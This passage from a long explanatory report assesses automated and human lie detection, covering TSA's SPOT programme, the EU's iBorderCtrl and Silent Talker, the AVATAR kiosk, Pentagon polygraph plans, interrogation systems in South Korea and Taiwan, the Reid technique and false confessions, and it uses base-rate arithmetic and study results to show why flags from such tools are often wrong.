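Most laboratory experiments use about as many lies as truths, as in the last row. At an airport, almost all the flags from a test rated "75% accurate" in such a study would be wrong, though a buyer may expect three in four to be right. Half the flags in the top row would be right only if the test flagged just 7 or 8 of the 99,990 honest travellers.

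The example also overstates how well the test would work, because it assumes that only the ten dangerous travellers lie. In practice, travellers also lie about cigarettes, overstayed visas and job plans, and a lie detector can't distinguish these lies from ones that hide a harmful plan. Someone with such a plan can also answer questions about their name and birthplace truthfully.

### Does a second check repair this?

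Suppose everyone flagged takes a second test, also 75% accurate, whose errors are independent of the first test's. About 6,250 innocent people would still be flagged, along with between 5 and 6 of the 10 dangerous travellers. The share of correct flags would rise from 0.03% to 0.09%. Most of the remaining flags would be right only after nine such tests in a row, and by then more than nine of the 10 dangerous travellers would have passed at least one test and been let through.

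Repeating a facial test would help even less, because it would tend to misjudge the same people again. A different kind of check, such as a luggage search, is much better. But then the search provides most of the evidence, and the lie detector is only used to choose whom to search. A fair comparison is therefore with searching the same number of people chosen at random. The next table shows this comparison for 100,000 travellers, 10 of them dangerous.

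| Accuracy of the test | People to search | Dangerous people among them | With random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46,001 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 25,005 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10,008 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The best statistical case for screening is that a test that is right 75% of the time triples the yield of each search. If one missed attacker could kill hundreds of people, 25,000 extra searches might be worth it. At 54%, the average for human judges, the gain nearly disappears. The argument therefore depends on how accurate the test is with real travellers, and on whether the search can find anything, since a bag search can reveal a weapon but not what someone intends to do.

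### Watching passengers at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried large-scale behavioural screening with trained officers instead of software. It began testing its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in 2003. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and the TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

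Officers worked in pairs and watched each passenger in the queue for less than 30 seconds. They looked for 94 signs of states such as stress, fear and deception, and scored them using a points system. If a passenger scored enough points, the officers searched them and made casual conversation while looking for further signs, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score passed a higher threshold, or a document looked forged, they called the police. The public version of the audit omits the list of signs, but The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* reports that it included micro-expressions.

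The officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening at 49 airports over two years. They passed about 8,700 of these to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The recorded reasons for arrest were forged documents, immigration offences, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". Arrests are a poor measure of success, because a warrant for an old offence has little to do with a threat to an aircraft, and the police may have no grounds to arrest someone who is planning an attack. TSA officials said that other agencies had received 50 to 60 referrals to check for links to terrorism, but that the TSA rarely heard the results.

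The programme's strongest evidence was a 2011 study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. It rightly compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had chosen by SPOT's rules with 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to pick out a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high risk.

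GAO found several reasons to distrust this result:

- The officers knew which passengers were the random ones, and may have searched them less carefully.
- Passengers chosen by SPOT's rules started with more points, so they needed fewer new signs to reach the threshold for calling the police. That alone would produce more arrests.
- Some officers improvised the random selection. At one airport they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger.

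The auditors also reanalysed the data on 41 of the signs and found that 18 were more common among passengers with a high-risk outcome, while 20 were more common among passengers without one. The records were too unreliable to put much trust in either count. But if the second count is even roughly right, officers were giving passengers points for signs associated with a lower chance of a high-risk outcome.

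Officers also applied the signs inconsistently. In 160 hours of work, some made no referrals and others made as many as 26. The airport where they worked explained more of this difference than any other factor the auditors examined. Of 25 officers interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the behaviours differently. In a small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with people of similar physical appearance, and they attributed the earlier result mainly to profiling.

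The department objected that laboratory research didn't apply to airports and that SPOT looked for fear and stress, not lies themselves. The auditors replied that the research included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that the TSA's own plans described the goal as finding people who intended harm. The department's narrower description also weakens its case, because if officers detect only stress, they need some further reason to think that stressed passengers are dangerous. Many passengers are stressed because they are late, tired or afraid of flying.

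Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA until the agency reported its evidence. The TSA cut the list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide the eyes are open, and cited 178 sources for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were items like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources contained valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, so 28 of the 36 signs had none. The TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary screening.

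All of this concerns human observers. Software could in principle remove the inconsistency by applying the same rule at every airport, but it can't make a sign useful if it has no connection with danger.

### Silent Talker and the virtual border guard

Between 2016 and 2019, the European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project meant to speed up checks at land borders. One component was an automated lie detector based on Silent Talker, a system from Manchester Metropolitan University.

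The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes an interview that travellers took on their own computers before the journey. They uploaded a picture of their passport, and then an animated man in a navy uniform asked them questions, including their surname and the purpose of the trip, while the webcam filmed their answers. At the border they showed a QR code to a guard, whose tablet displayed a score out of 100.

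*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Silent Talker classified answers. The system tracked 38 features of the eyes, face and head position, such as whether the left eye was half closed, and summarised them over one-second windows. A neural network scored each window from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive), and the system averaged the scores for each answer. It classified an answer as deceptive if the average was +0.05 or more, truthful if it was −0.05 or less, and "unknown" otherwise. For example, four windows scoring 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 have an average of 0.05, so the system would classify the answer as deceptive.

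The developers let the network find its own combinations of "microgestures", movements as small as an eyelid going from open to half shut, rather than relying on Ekman's theory. They wrote that studies of micro-expressions were not persuasive evidence for using them at borders, and that no single sign of lying works. Their approach avoids a disputed theory, but it also means that only test results can justify the system.

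In this small test, 32 volunteers packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions from a still picture of the guard, which a researcher controlled. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 had a false identity and a forbidden item hidden in a perfume box: soap powder representing drugs, a test tube representing a biological weapon, or seeds.

The network was correct about 96% of the time when windows from the same people appeared in both training and testing. The researchers then trained it on 30 people and tested it on the remaining liar and truth-teller, repeating this nine times with a different pair held back. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to 75.55% for truth-tellers and 73.66% for liars, because the earlier score came partly from recognising speakers, which also inflates scores on the courtroom clips.

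Accuracy varied widely between people, with the system right 100% of the time about some and 10% of the time about one liar. If the nine pairs were all different people, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 94% for truth-tellers and from about 47% to 100% for liars, so the system may do no better than guessing with liars. The researchers set the thresholds by hand using data from the same experiment. A rule that called every woman a liar and every man truthful would have correctly classified 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%.

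The task may have made the liars easier to detect. They were reciting a life history they had just learned, while the truth-tellers gave their own names. A network could succeed by detecting the effort of remembering, which a smuggler travelling on his own passport doesn't have to make.

O'Shea and colleagues presented the work as a first stage and said that they needed more data. Earlier results for Silent Talker are also unclear. For a 2006 study with 39 participants, O'Shea and colleagues give results of 74% to 87%, while Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, give 63% to 70%.

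### What happened at the border

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but it marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman said the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw the result only after formally requesting her data.

One case can't establish an error rate, but this one is what we would expect from the laboratory test. If the system wrongly marks 24.45% of truthful answers as false, an honest person who answers 16 questions will have an average of 3.9 marked as false. If the errors were independent, only about one honest traveller in 90 would have none. Since the system sorted people into risk levels by the number of answers it marked as false, the choice of cut-off would have greatly affected how many honest travellers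 it classed as risky.

The project ran pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Its official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, says the work "validated the basic concept" and produced promising results for individual modules, but gives no error rates. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the EU's home affairs commissioner conceded that the project had not evaluated how many people the system labelled as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. Without those figures, the pilots could show that the equipment worked and guards could use it, but not that it detected lies.

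Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, had sued the EU's research agency in March 2019 for documents on the system's reliability, ethics and legality. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to release passages that discussed such technology in general. It could withhold passages about iBorderCtrl's own tools, including those on the risk of false positives, to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer appealed for full access and lost in September 2023.

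Breyer campaigns against the technology, but *EU*, a statement by the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, gives the same account of the first court's reasoning. Commercial secrecy is a common reason to protect source code, but a weaker reason to withhold error rates, which would reveal little about how a product works and are the first thing a border agency would need to know.

### The AVATAR kiosk

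The University of Arizona developed a similar virtual interviewer, the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time (AVATAR), for use in a kiosk. According to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), Frontex, the EU's border agency, has funded research there since 2009 on the accuracy of automated deception detection.

The kiosk is based on the claim that an artificial interviewer can ask everyone the same questions in the same manner while sensors record their responses. In experiments published in 2011, Jay Nunamaker, Judee Burgoon and colleagues had participants try to smuggle a mock bomb past such an interviewer. O'Shea and colleagues took the results as limited evidence that an avatar can provoke signs of deception. They also noted that such systems tend to rely on the voice or the skin's electrical activity, and to use arousal as a proxy for lying.

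Success with a mock bomb is therefore not evidence for facial analysis, and arousal has the same weakness as SPOT's signs of stress. A 2016 competition used recordings of deceptive speech from the same university, and the entries that O'Shea and colleagues looked at averaged about 67% accuracy across lies and truths. At that accuracy, screening 100,000 travellers would flag about 33,000 innocent people and catch 6 or 7 of the 10.

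*Unobtrusive deception detection*, a chapter on such technology, cautions that the signs of lying vary with the liar's strategy, the consequences and the style of interview. A kiosk gives every traveller the same style of interview, but it can't control their strategies or what they have at stake.

### The Pentagon's new polygraph

Governments also screen their own employees. In its 2027 budget request, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, asked for $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the plan includes sensors that don't touch the body and AI to score the results. Congress had not approved the money when the article appeared in September.

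The agency had already tried EyeDetect, a commercial alternative to the polygraph that measures eye movements and pupil size while a person answers questions on a screen. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2022 had mixed results, but the research continued and Congress added $3 million for it the following year.

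Presentation slides suggested that the Pentagon was also preparing tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When a journalist asked about criticism of this work, the agency replied on September 30, 2026 that its current research on modernising the polygraph did not involve facial action coding, micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, adds that the agency also ruled out generative AI and large language models, but said it would keep monitoring new techniques for possible use.

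The agency has a strong interest in catching liars and a budget for it, but it is not currently working on the method that Ekman made famous. That decision isn't evidence that the method fails, because the agency gave no test results as a reason. It didn't rule out cameras pointed at the face, either. In 2023 the Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes, neither of which uses facial action coding. One company says it can measure heart and breathing rates with an ordinary camera, and the other's device tracks head movement, skin temperature and pore activity. The agency also didn't address the other AI models on its slides, which search language for signs of deception.

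The same arithmetic applies even with better sensors. About 50 officers of the Joint Staff had taken polygraph tests by September 2026, during a search for the sources of leaks. If one of them were the source and the test were right 75% of the time, it would flag about 12 innocent officers and have a 75% chance of flagging the guilty one. A flagged officer would therefore have only about a 6% chance of being the source. Those odds are still far better than at an airport, because the group is small and the question is specific.

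JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, drew a similar distinction in 2008. According to *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021), they found that the polygraph does much better than chance when the questions concern a specific incident but isn't useful for screening. They also found no scientific evidence that any method could detect what a person intends to do.

### Deterrence

Supporters of screening can reply that it works partly by deterrence. A smuggler who expects a lie detector may stay at home, and the number of people caught doesn't measure that benefit.

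The deterrence argument is plausible, but it depends on what smugglers believe about the machine rather than on its accuracy. The JASON scientists, who considered voice stress analysis useless, joked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper and could also persuade people that a lie detector was in place. The box would also not flag anyone. Deterrence may justify installing a visible camera, but not acting on the scores. The deterrent effect may also fade as people learn how often the system fails, and a well-organised group could find out whom it flags by sending through members with nothing to hide.

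Deterrence is hard to measure. Federal air marshal officials gave that reason for having no data on their programme's deterrent effect, according to Truthout's *Government watchdog questions value of post 9/11 travel security measures*. But an agency could test for it by announcing lie detection at randomly chosen crossings, then searching a random sample of travellers both there and at other crossings. If the announcement deterred smugglers, the searches would find less contraband where the agency had made it, although some smugglers might only have moved to another crossing.

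### One cue among several

The more common defence is that nobody would rely on the score alone. In iBorderCtrl, the score was one part of a wider risk assessment that included document and identity checks, and a guard made the final decision. Silent Talker's inventors were similarly modest in an early Manchester Metropolitan University announcement, *Intelligent lie-detector*, saying the system was good enough to prompt a change of questions or a second interview.

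Combining weak evidence is sensible, though a weak cue may not change what a guard does. A flag from a test that is right 75% of the time triples the odds that a person is lying. For an ordinary traveller in the first example, the chance of a harmful plan rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300, which is still too low to justify action. If a traveller's passport already looks suspicious, with perhaps a 10% chance of being forged, a flag raises that chance to 25% and a clear result lowers it to about 4%. But a guard would examine that passport whatever the result. If the test is right only 54% of the time, a flag raises the 10% to 11.5%.

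The software's score helps only if it improves the guard's decisions. The guard has to know how much weight to give it, and nobody could know this for iBorderCtrl without error rates from the border. The score must also tell the guard something new. If the guard already distrusts a traveller for being nervous and the software reacts to the same nervousness, its score isn't independent evidence.

Guards may also give an automated result too much weight. Minkin and Brandner warn that its apparent authority could lead experts to wrong decisions, and they argue that the system should outperform those experts before anyone uses it. For comparison, they cite parole officers who averaged 76.7% accuracy after training. That is an unusually high bar, since experts in Bond and DePaulo's survey averaged about 54%. A system that really was right 75% of the time with travellers would therefore be a large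 improvement on most guards.

Guards are just as likely to make the opposite mistake, because a guard who follows up thousands of flags and finds nothing will learn to ignore them, including the few that are right. To find out which mistake guards make, an agency could show them the real score for some travellers and hide it for others, then search both groups the same way. The searches would show whether guards who saw the score found more contraband, and how many more innocent people they stopped in the process.

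## How reliable would it be in a police interrogation?

Police usually question people they already have some reason to suspect, so a larger share of a lie detector's flags would be correct than in an airport queue. The size of the difference depends on the detector's accuracy with suspects, which no published study appears to have measured for a facial system. Such a study would need recorded police interviews and independent evidence of which statements were lies.

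Developers have mostly used recordings from courtrooms, laboratories and game shows, but two projects, one in South Korea and one in Taiwan, have built systems specifically for interrogation.

### FacialCueNet and the hidden gift card

In 2023, South Korean researchers presented FacialCueNet as a lie detector for criminal interrogations. A neural network analyses images of the face, together with OpenFace readings of five action units, gaze, facial symmetry and micro-expressions. The system also highlights the moments and areas of the face that most influenced its result, for an investigator to review.

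FacialCueNet correctly classified about 88% of 104 trial clips in a within-dataset test, but those clips have the problems with labels and repeated speakers described earlier. The researchers therefore also made their own recordings, with advice from professional polygraph examiners.

In one experiment, 105 healthy adults each chose one of three gift cards and hid it in the laboratory or in their clothes. An experimenter then showed them a picture of each card and asked whether it was the hidden one. Participants had to answer "no" every time, so each round produced two truths and one lie. They received double pay if the experimenter couldn't guess the card. A program analysed their facial expressions during the five seconds after each "no".

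In cross-validation on the first round, the program was right 71.75% of the time, and the researchers report similar results for the second. Always answering "truth" would have been right 66.7% of the time. The program's published recall of 92% fits the other figures only if it refers to truths. In that case, the program recognised about 194 of the 210 truths but caught only about 33 of the 105 lies.

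A flag would still carry some information, since the program marked about 31% of lies and 8% of truths as deceptive. The researchers reasonably argue that an interrogation tool should seldom mistake truth for deception. But before testing the program on the second round, they had trained it on labelled truths and lies from the same 105 people. Police would have no labelled lies from a new suspect about the crime under investigation.

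Everyone in the experiment had also hidden a card, so the results don't show how often the program would have flagged an innocent person who answered all three questions truthfully. Nobody risked prison, had to explain where they had been or faced a follow-up question. The program may even have detected recognition instead of lying, since participants saw a picture of the card they had hidden.

The largest differences in facial movement were in blinking (AU45), lip tightening (AU23) and dimpling of the cheeks (AU14), all of which were less frequent during lies. This suggests that the participants were keeping their faces still rather than showing leakage, which should add brief movements. An honest person with an inexpressive face also keeps their face still.

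### A system for Taiwan's interrogation rooms

*The use of artificial intelligence in interrogation* (Wu, Liu and Huang, 2023) describes a system developed at Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau. It feeds action units from OpenFace into a classifier and uses the cameras already installed in interrogation rooms, so that it can assess suspects without their knowledge. The aim is to expose lies immediately and get suspects to confess.

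The bureau tested the system on the usual public collections, where it scored 95% on trial clips, 91% on MU3D and 88% on Bag-of-Lies. DecepGPT, by Huang and colleagues, scored 61% on MU3D, 30 percentage points lower.

*The use of artificial intelligence in interrogations*, a follow-up paper by Wu, Liu and Huang (2024), suggests why. They report splitting the videos into 30 frames per second, then using 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing. If they assigned the frames at random, about 91% of the test frames had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. A program could then score very well just by recognising the clip.

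The later version displays a "confession probability" based on lie scores, emotion and heart rate. It starts each person's credibility at 100% and lowers it when it detects lies. But the training clips were labelled as true or deceptive, not by whether the speaker later confessed, so the displayed probability has no demonstrated connection with confessing.

The bureau bases its argument for exposing lies on a survey of 20 suspects who had confessed. Fifteen said that having their lies exposed had influenced them, and the bureau infers that 75% of people would tell the truth if investigators detected their lies at once. The survey can't show this because it left out everyone who hadn't confessed. Of the 20 suspects, 16 said they had confessed partly to leave the interrogation room sooner, and 14 had felt under pressure, both of which could also lead an innocent person to confess.

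Both papers also recommend a low detection threshold so that investigators don't miss anything important, but this would produce more false positives. In the follow-up's comparison of ten videos, one truthful speaker's heart rate rose because of sadness, and the researchers warned that emotional responses could lead to wrong verdicts.

### How well do officers judge real suspects?

In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) tested 99 police officers on the kind of recordings that facial systems lack, showing them truths and lies from videotaped interviews with suspects. The officers judged 54 clips and were right 65% of the time, according to Vrij's *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve*. This is well above the 54% average in laboratory studies, and it supports Ekman's argument that experiments with trivial lies underestimate how well people can detect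 lying.

The officers' accuracy may have had little to do with the suspects' faces. Officers who mentioned cues in the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, while those who mentioned averted eyes or fidgeting tended to be less accurate. Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy. Vrij adds that officers did worse the more they believed in the signs of lying that police manuals recommend.

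The Psychologist reports that in a later study with real suspects, experienced officers judged four sets of clips and were right 72% of the time (70% for truths and 73% for lies), though they thought they had done no better than chance. The officers could consider what suspects said as well as how they looked, so the result doesn't show that automated analysis of the face alone would be as accurate.

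Higher stakes don't always make lies easier to detect. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of high-stakes deception, reports that officers who watched people plead publicly for missing relatives detected lies no better than chance. It also cites a study in which psychopathic offenders were more than twice as likely as other offenders to get parole after an interview. A convincing manner may therefore fool professionals even when they question the person themselves.

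### What suspects do when they lie

Mann, Vrij and Bull had earlier compared truths and lies told by 16 suspects in cases such as murder, rape and arson. They used only statements that forensic evidence or reliable witnesses had confirmed or contradicted, and matched the truths and lies as closely as they could. For example, one suspect described in detail how he or she had helped to kill someone, and later denied any involvement.

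The suspects paused more and blinked less when they lied, but they didn't look away or fidget more. Nervousness usually increases blinking, while hard thinking reduces it, so Vrij concluded that mental effort had affected the suspects more than fear. He suggested that many people suspected of serious crimes are used to police interviews. If so, a program that treats fear as a sign of lying could miss experienced offenders and flag innocent people questioned for the first time.

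Reduced blinking is one of the more promising facial cues to lying, because it appeared in both these interviews and the gift-card experiment, and a camera can count blinks. But DePaulo's survey found slightly more blinking during lies, and an honest suspect who is thinking hard may also blink less.

Davis, Markus and colleagues (2005), in *Behavioral Cues to Deception vs. Topic Incriminating Potential in Criminal Confessions*, tried to separate the effect of lying from the effect of a threatening topic. They studied 28 people, all later convicted, who gave videotaped statements to prosecutors after police interrogated them. Investigators used laboratory tests, crime-scene analysis and witness accounts to identify 229 true and 108 false statements. Trained students who didn't know which statements were false then rated how incriminating each statement's topic was.

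| Topic of the statement | Statements | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information, such as a nickname | 37 | 0% |
| Background, such as how the suspect knew the victim | 72 | 24% |
| Circumstances of the crime, such as the victim's movements | 63 | 46% |
| What the suspect or an accomplice did | 165 | 38% |

The suspects generally spoke faster, gestured more and became more animated when the topic was more incriminating, whether or not they were lying. Innocent suspects have to discuss incriminating topics too. A program that mistook these reactions for signs of deception could still score better than chance. For example, a rule that marked every statement in the last two rows as a lie would have caught 84% of the lies but also flagged 60% of the truths.

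Other behaviours were more closely connected with lying, including repeated words, bursts of stumbling speech, prolonged headshaking, exaggerated expressions or gestures, and adding "I don't know" to an answer. At least one of these five signs appeared in 48% of the lies and 7% of the truths. Classifying the statements by these signs was 78% accurate, compared with 68% for always answering "true". Davis and colleagues had chosen the five signs using these same statements, so accuracy on new suspects would probably be lower.

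Facial software would also be hard to use on existing police tapes. In these recordings, the cameras filmed the suspects from the waist up, and the picture was too poor for the researchers to code blinks or subtle facial expressions. Better cameras would solve that problem, but the software would still have to find the lies. In the researchers' experience, lies in confessions were often brief remarks within otherwise truthful passages, and the statements they studied lasted five seconds on average. If a suspect tells one five-second lie in a 50-second answer, nine tenths of the facial measurements come from truthful speech.

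If each short statement is scored separately, false positives can add up over a long interrogation. If the 8% false positive rate from the gift-card experiment applied to suspects, an innocent person who gave 300 short answers would collect about 24 false flags. The investigator might mistake these errors for a pattern of lying. The suspect would also grow tired, so a baseline recorded in the first ten minutes might no longer fit after several hours.

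### The Othello error

In *Telling Lies*, Ekman used the term "Othello error" for mistaking a truthful person's fear of being disbelieved for a liar's fear of being caught. The name comes from Shakespeare's *Othello*, in which Othello accuses his wife, Desdemona, of adultery and takes her distress as proof. She is innocent, and is upset because she can't make him believe her.

Ekman recognised that the threat of severe punishment can increase both a guilty person's fear of being caught and an innocent person's fear of being disbelieved. Higher stakes therefore help a detector only if they change the guilty person's reaction more than the innocent person's, or in a different way.

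The questions can also affect a suspect's expressions. A suspect may look angry because an officer has just called him a liar, or surprised because the officer has shown him a photograph he didn't know existed. Investigators usually become more confrontational as they become more suspicious, so the questions that follow a suspected lie may produce expressions that seem to confirm it.

Testing a detector in real interrogations is difficult for a related reason. Researchers need to know who was guilty, and they may be tempted to rely on confessions. But suppose police interrogate only the people a detector flags, and researchers count each confession as proof of guilt. Every confirmed case will then be one in which the detector seems to have been right. Even a detector that flagged people at random could appear perfect, because the study would leave out the liars it missed and count innocent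 people who confessed as correct detections.

### The Reid technique and false confessions

The Reid technique, a widely taught American interrogation method, depends on an early judgement of whether the suspect is lying. It begins with the Behavior Analysis Interview, which is meant to be non-accusatory. The investigator asks some questions designed to provoke different reactions from guilty and innocent people, such as what should happen to whoever committed the crime, and considers both the answers and the suspect's behaviour. If the investigator decides that the suspect is guilty, an interrogation may follow. The investigator then states that the suspect did it, discourages denials and offers moral excuses that make the crime easier to admit, a tactic called minimisation.

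A wrong judgement in the first stage therefore exposes an innocent person to the second. Police training and experience may make this more likely. According to Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection*, a 2002 review and study by Meissner and Kassin found that neither was associated with better lie detection, but that people with both were more inclined to think others were lying. In an earlier experiment by Kassin and Fong, students trained to use the Reid technique's behavioural signs were less accurate and more confident than untrained students.

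Suspicion then affects how investigators behave. In a 2003 experiment, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky had students question people about a mock theft, and led some of the students to expect guilt. Those students asked more questions that presumed guilt and tried harder to get a confession. They pressed innocent people hardest, apparently because they mistook truthful denials for stubborn resistance. Other people, who heard only the suspects' side of the interviews, thought suspects sounded more defensive when the interviewer had expected guilt.

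Experiments have also tested whether pressure leads to false confessions. In 2005, Melissa Russano and colleagues had students solve problems with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. In some sessions, the partner persuaded the student to break the rules by sharing an answer. An interviewer later accused every student of cheating and asked for a signed confession. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that half the accused are guilty.

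| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Share of confessions that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 88% |
| Offer of a deal | 72% | 14% | 84% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 67% |

The tactics drew more confessions from guilty students, which explains their appeal to the police. But using both together made innocent students about seven times as likely to confess. Admitting to cheating in a university experiment is far less serious than admitting to murder, so the percentages don't apply directly to police work, but innocent people do confess to serious crimes. At the time of Kassin, Meissner and Norwick's 2005 study, confessions had featured in 20% to 25% of the wrongful convictions overturned by DNA evidence. The share of all confessions that are false is unknown.

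Kassin and colleagues tested whether students and police investigators could tell true confessions from false ones, using prison inmates who confessed either to their real crimes or to invented ones. The students were generally more accurate than the investigators, who were more confident and more likely to believe the confessions. Seeing the speaker apparently reduced accuracy, since both groups did better with sound alone than with video.

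An investigator could use a facial lie detector's score as a reason to begin an interrogation, or present it to the suspect as evidence. Police have presented polygraph results to suspects in this way. In 1973, officers in Connecticut told 18-year-old Peter Reilly that he had failed a polygraph test about his mother's murder. He began to doubt his memory and confessed, but the case against him later collapsed when evidence emerged that he had been elsewhere.

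The technique's defenders say critics blame it for practices it forbids. Reid and Associates, the company that teaches it, says investigators should consider the facts of the case and clusters of behaviour rather than any single sign. It attributes false confessions to threats, promises of leniency and other departures from the training. The experiment partly supports this defence, since the false confession rate was by far the highest when interviewers combined minimisation with an offer of a deal. But minimisation alone, which the technique teaches, tripled the rate from 6% to 18%.

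Defenders can also cite a 1994 study by Horvath, Jayne and Buckley, in which trained evaluators watched 60 real Behavior Analysis Interviews and were scored as right about 86% of the time, excluding cases they considered inconclusive. But conclusive evidence was available in only two of the 60 cases, so the researchers did not know for certain who was guilty in the rest. Vrij, Mann and Fisher later tested the interview in a mock theft, where they knew who was lying, and the liars' and truth-tellers' responses did not differ in the way the technique predicts.

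### What people do with a machine's verdict

iBorderCtrl left the final decision to a guard. Leaving it to an investigator would protect suspects only if the investigator could tell when the software was wrong. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested whether people can correct a lie detector's mistakes.

They collected 1,640 written descriptions of plans for the coming week. Some participants described their own plans, while others pretended that someone else's plans were their own. A program trained on the kinds of words people used then judged statements it hadn't seen before. Another 586 people judged the same statements on a scale from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. Some started from the program's score and could change it freely, some could move it by no more than 10 points out of 100, and the rest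 never saw it.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths marked as lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| People limited to small changes | 67% | 60% | 26% |

People who could overrule the program eliminated its entire advantage. They moved its scores towards "truthful", more for lies than for truths. They also didn't help with the cases that were difficult for the program. But their leniency reduced false accusations from 40% of truthful statements to 24%. Which result is better depends on how much worse it is to accuse an honest person than to believe a liar.

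A 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues shows how an algorithm can encourage accusations. They trained a program that detected lies in written statements better than people did. They then paid other participants for good judgements and let them decide whether to accuse the writers. Without the program, people were reluctant to accuse anyone. When they could ask for its verdict, only a minority did, but that minority consistently relied on it. People who received a verdict without asking were less willing to make an accusation based on it.

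Both experiments used text, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well software detects lies from faces. The participants' behaviour is more likely to carry over to interrogations, though not unchanged. A detective who chooses to use a lie detector resembles the participants who asked for a verdict, and may be just as ready to follow an accusation. The leniency in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study came from ordinary people judging strangers' plans. A detective who already presumes guilt may accept results that flag a lie and overrule those that clear the suspect, which would increase false accusations instead of reducing them.

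Detectives also have information that the participants lacked. Kleinberg and Verschuere acknowledge that their judges often couldn't know whether a described plan was plausible, whereas a detective may be able to check a statement against a case file. The detective could use that information to help correct a machine's judgment, but could also use it to catch the lie without a machine.

### Methods based on what suspects say

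Vrij describes a murder suspect who gave detectives a detailed account of visiting a village market on the afternoon in question. The detectives knew the market had been cancelled that day, so they could tell the story was false without analysing the suspect's facial expressions. They could also have explained their reasoning to anyone who doubted it.

The strategic use of evidence, a method developed by the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag, Maria Hartwig and colleagues, is designed to create such contradictions. Suppose detectives have footage of the man's car near the warehouse. If they show it immediately, a guilty man can invent an innocent reason for being there. If they first ask for a full account of his evening, and then ask whether he drove near the warehouse, he has to decide what to admit without knowing what evidence they have. An innocent man will usually mention the trip, while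 a guilty one has a reason to leave it out.

In a 2006 experiment, Hartwig and colleagues trained some police trainees in this method before they questioned people about a mock theft. The trained group judged 85% of the suspects correctly, and the untrained group 56%. That difference is much larger than most in this field, but the trainees had reliable, relevant evidence, which real detectives may lack. An innocent person can also forget a short drive, or lie about it for an unrelated reason.

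Other methods make lying harder to sustain. In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2007), Vrij, Mann and colleagues had 80 mock suspects lie or tell the truth about a staged event, and asked some to tell the story in reverse order. The reverse-order interviews contained many more signs of deception, and police officers who watched them were better at telling lies from truths. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Vrij, Fisher and Blank reported an average accuracy of 71% for methods of this kind and 56% for ordinary interviews. Timothy Levine and colleagues objected that weak comparison groups and flawed experiments had exaggerated the advantage.

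Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman designed the cognitive interview to help cooperative witnesses remember, for example by having them picture the scene again and report every detail without interruption. In experiments, it consistently produces many more correct details and slightly more incorrect ones. With a suspect, the extra details give the police more to check.

Questioning can also work very well when the interviewer is free to pursue an answer. In another cheating experiment, described in The Psychologist, experts interviewed 89 students and got confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, with no false confessions. Their accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 100%. Most of this success came from the confessions, since believing everyone who didn't confess would have given the right answer in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93%. In a similar study, *Police officers' ability to detect lies within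 a deception paradigm*, 11 experienced officers interviewed 234 men and correctly classified over 90% of them. Confessions would be harder to get in a murder case, because cheating is easier to admit, but both results are far better than people achieve by watching recordings of strangers.

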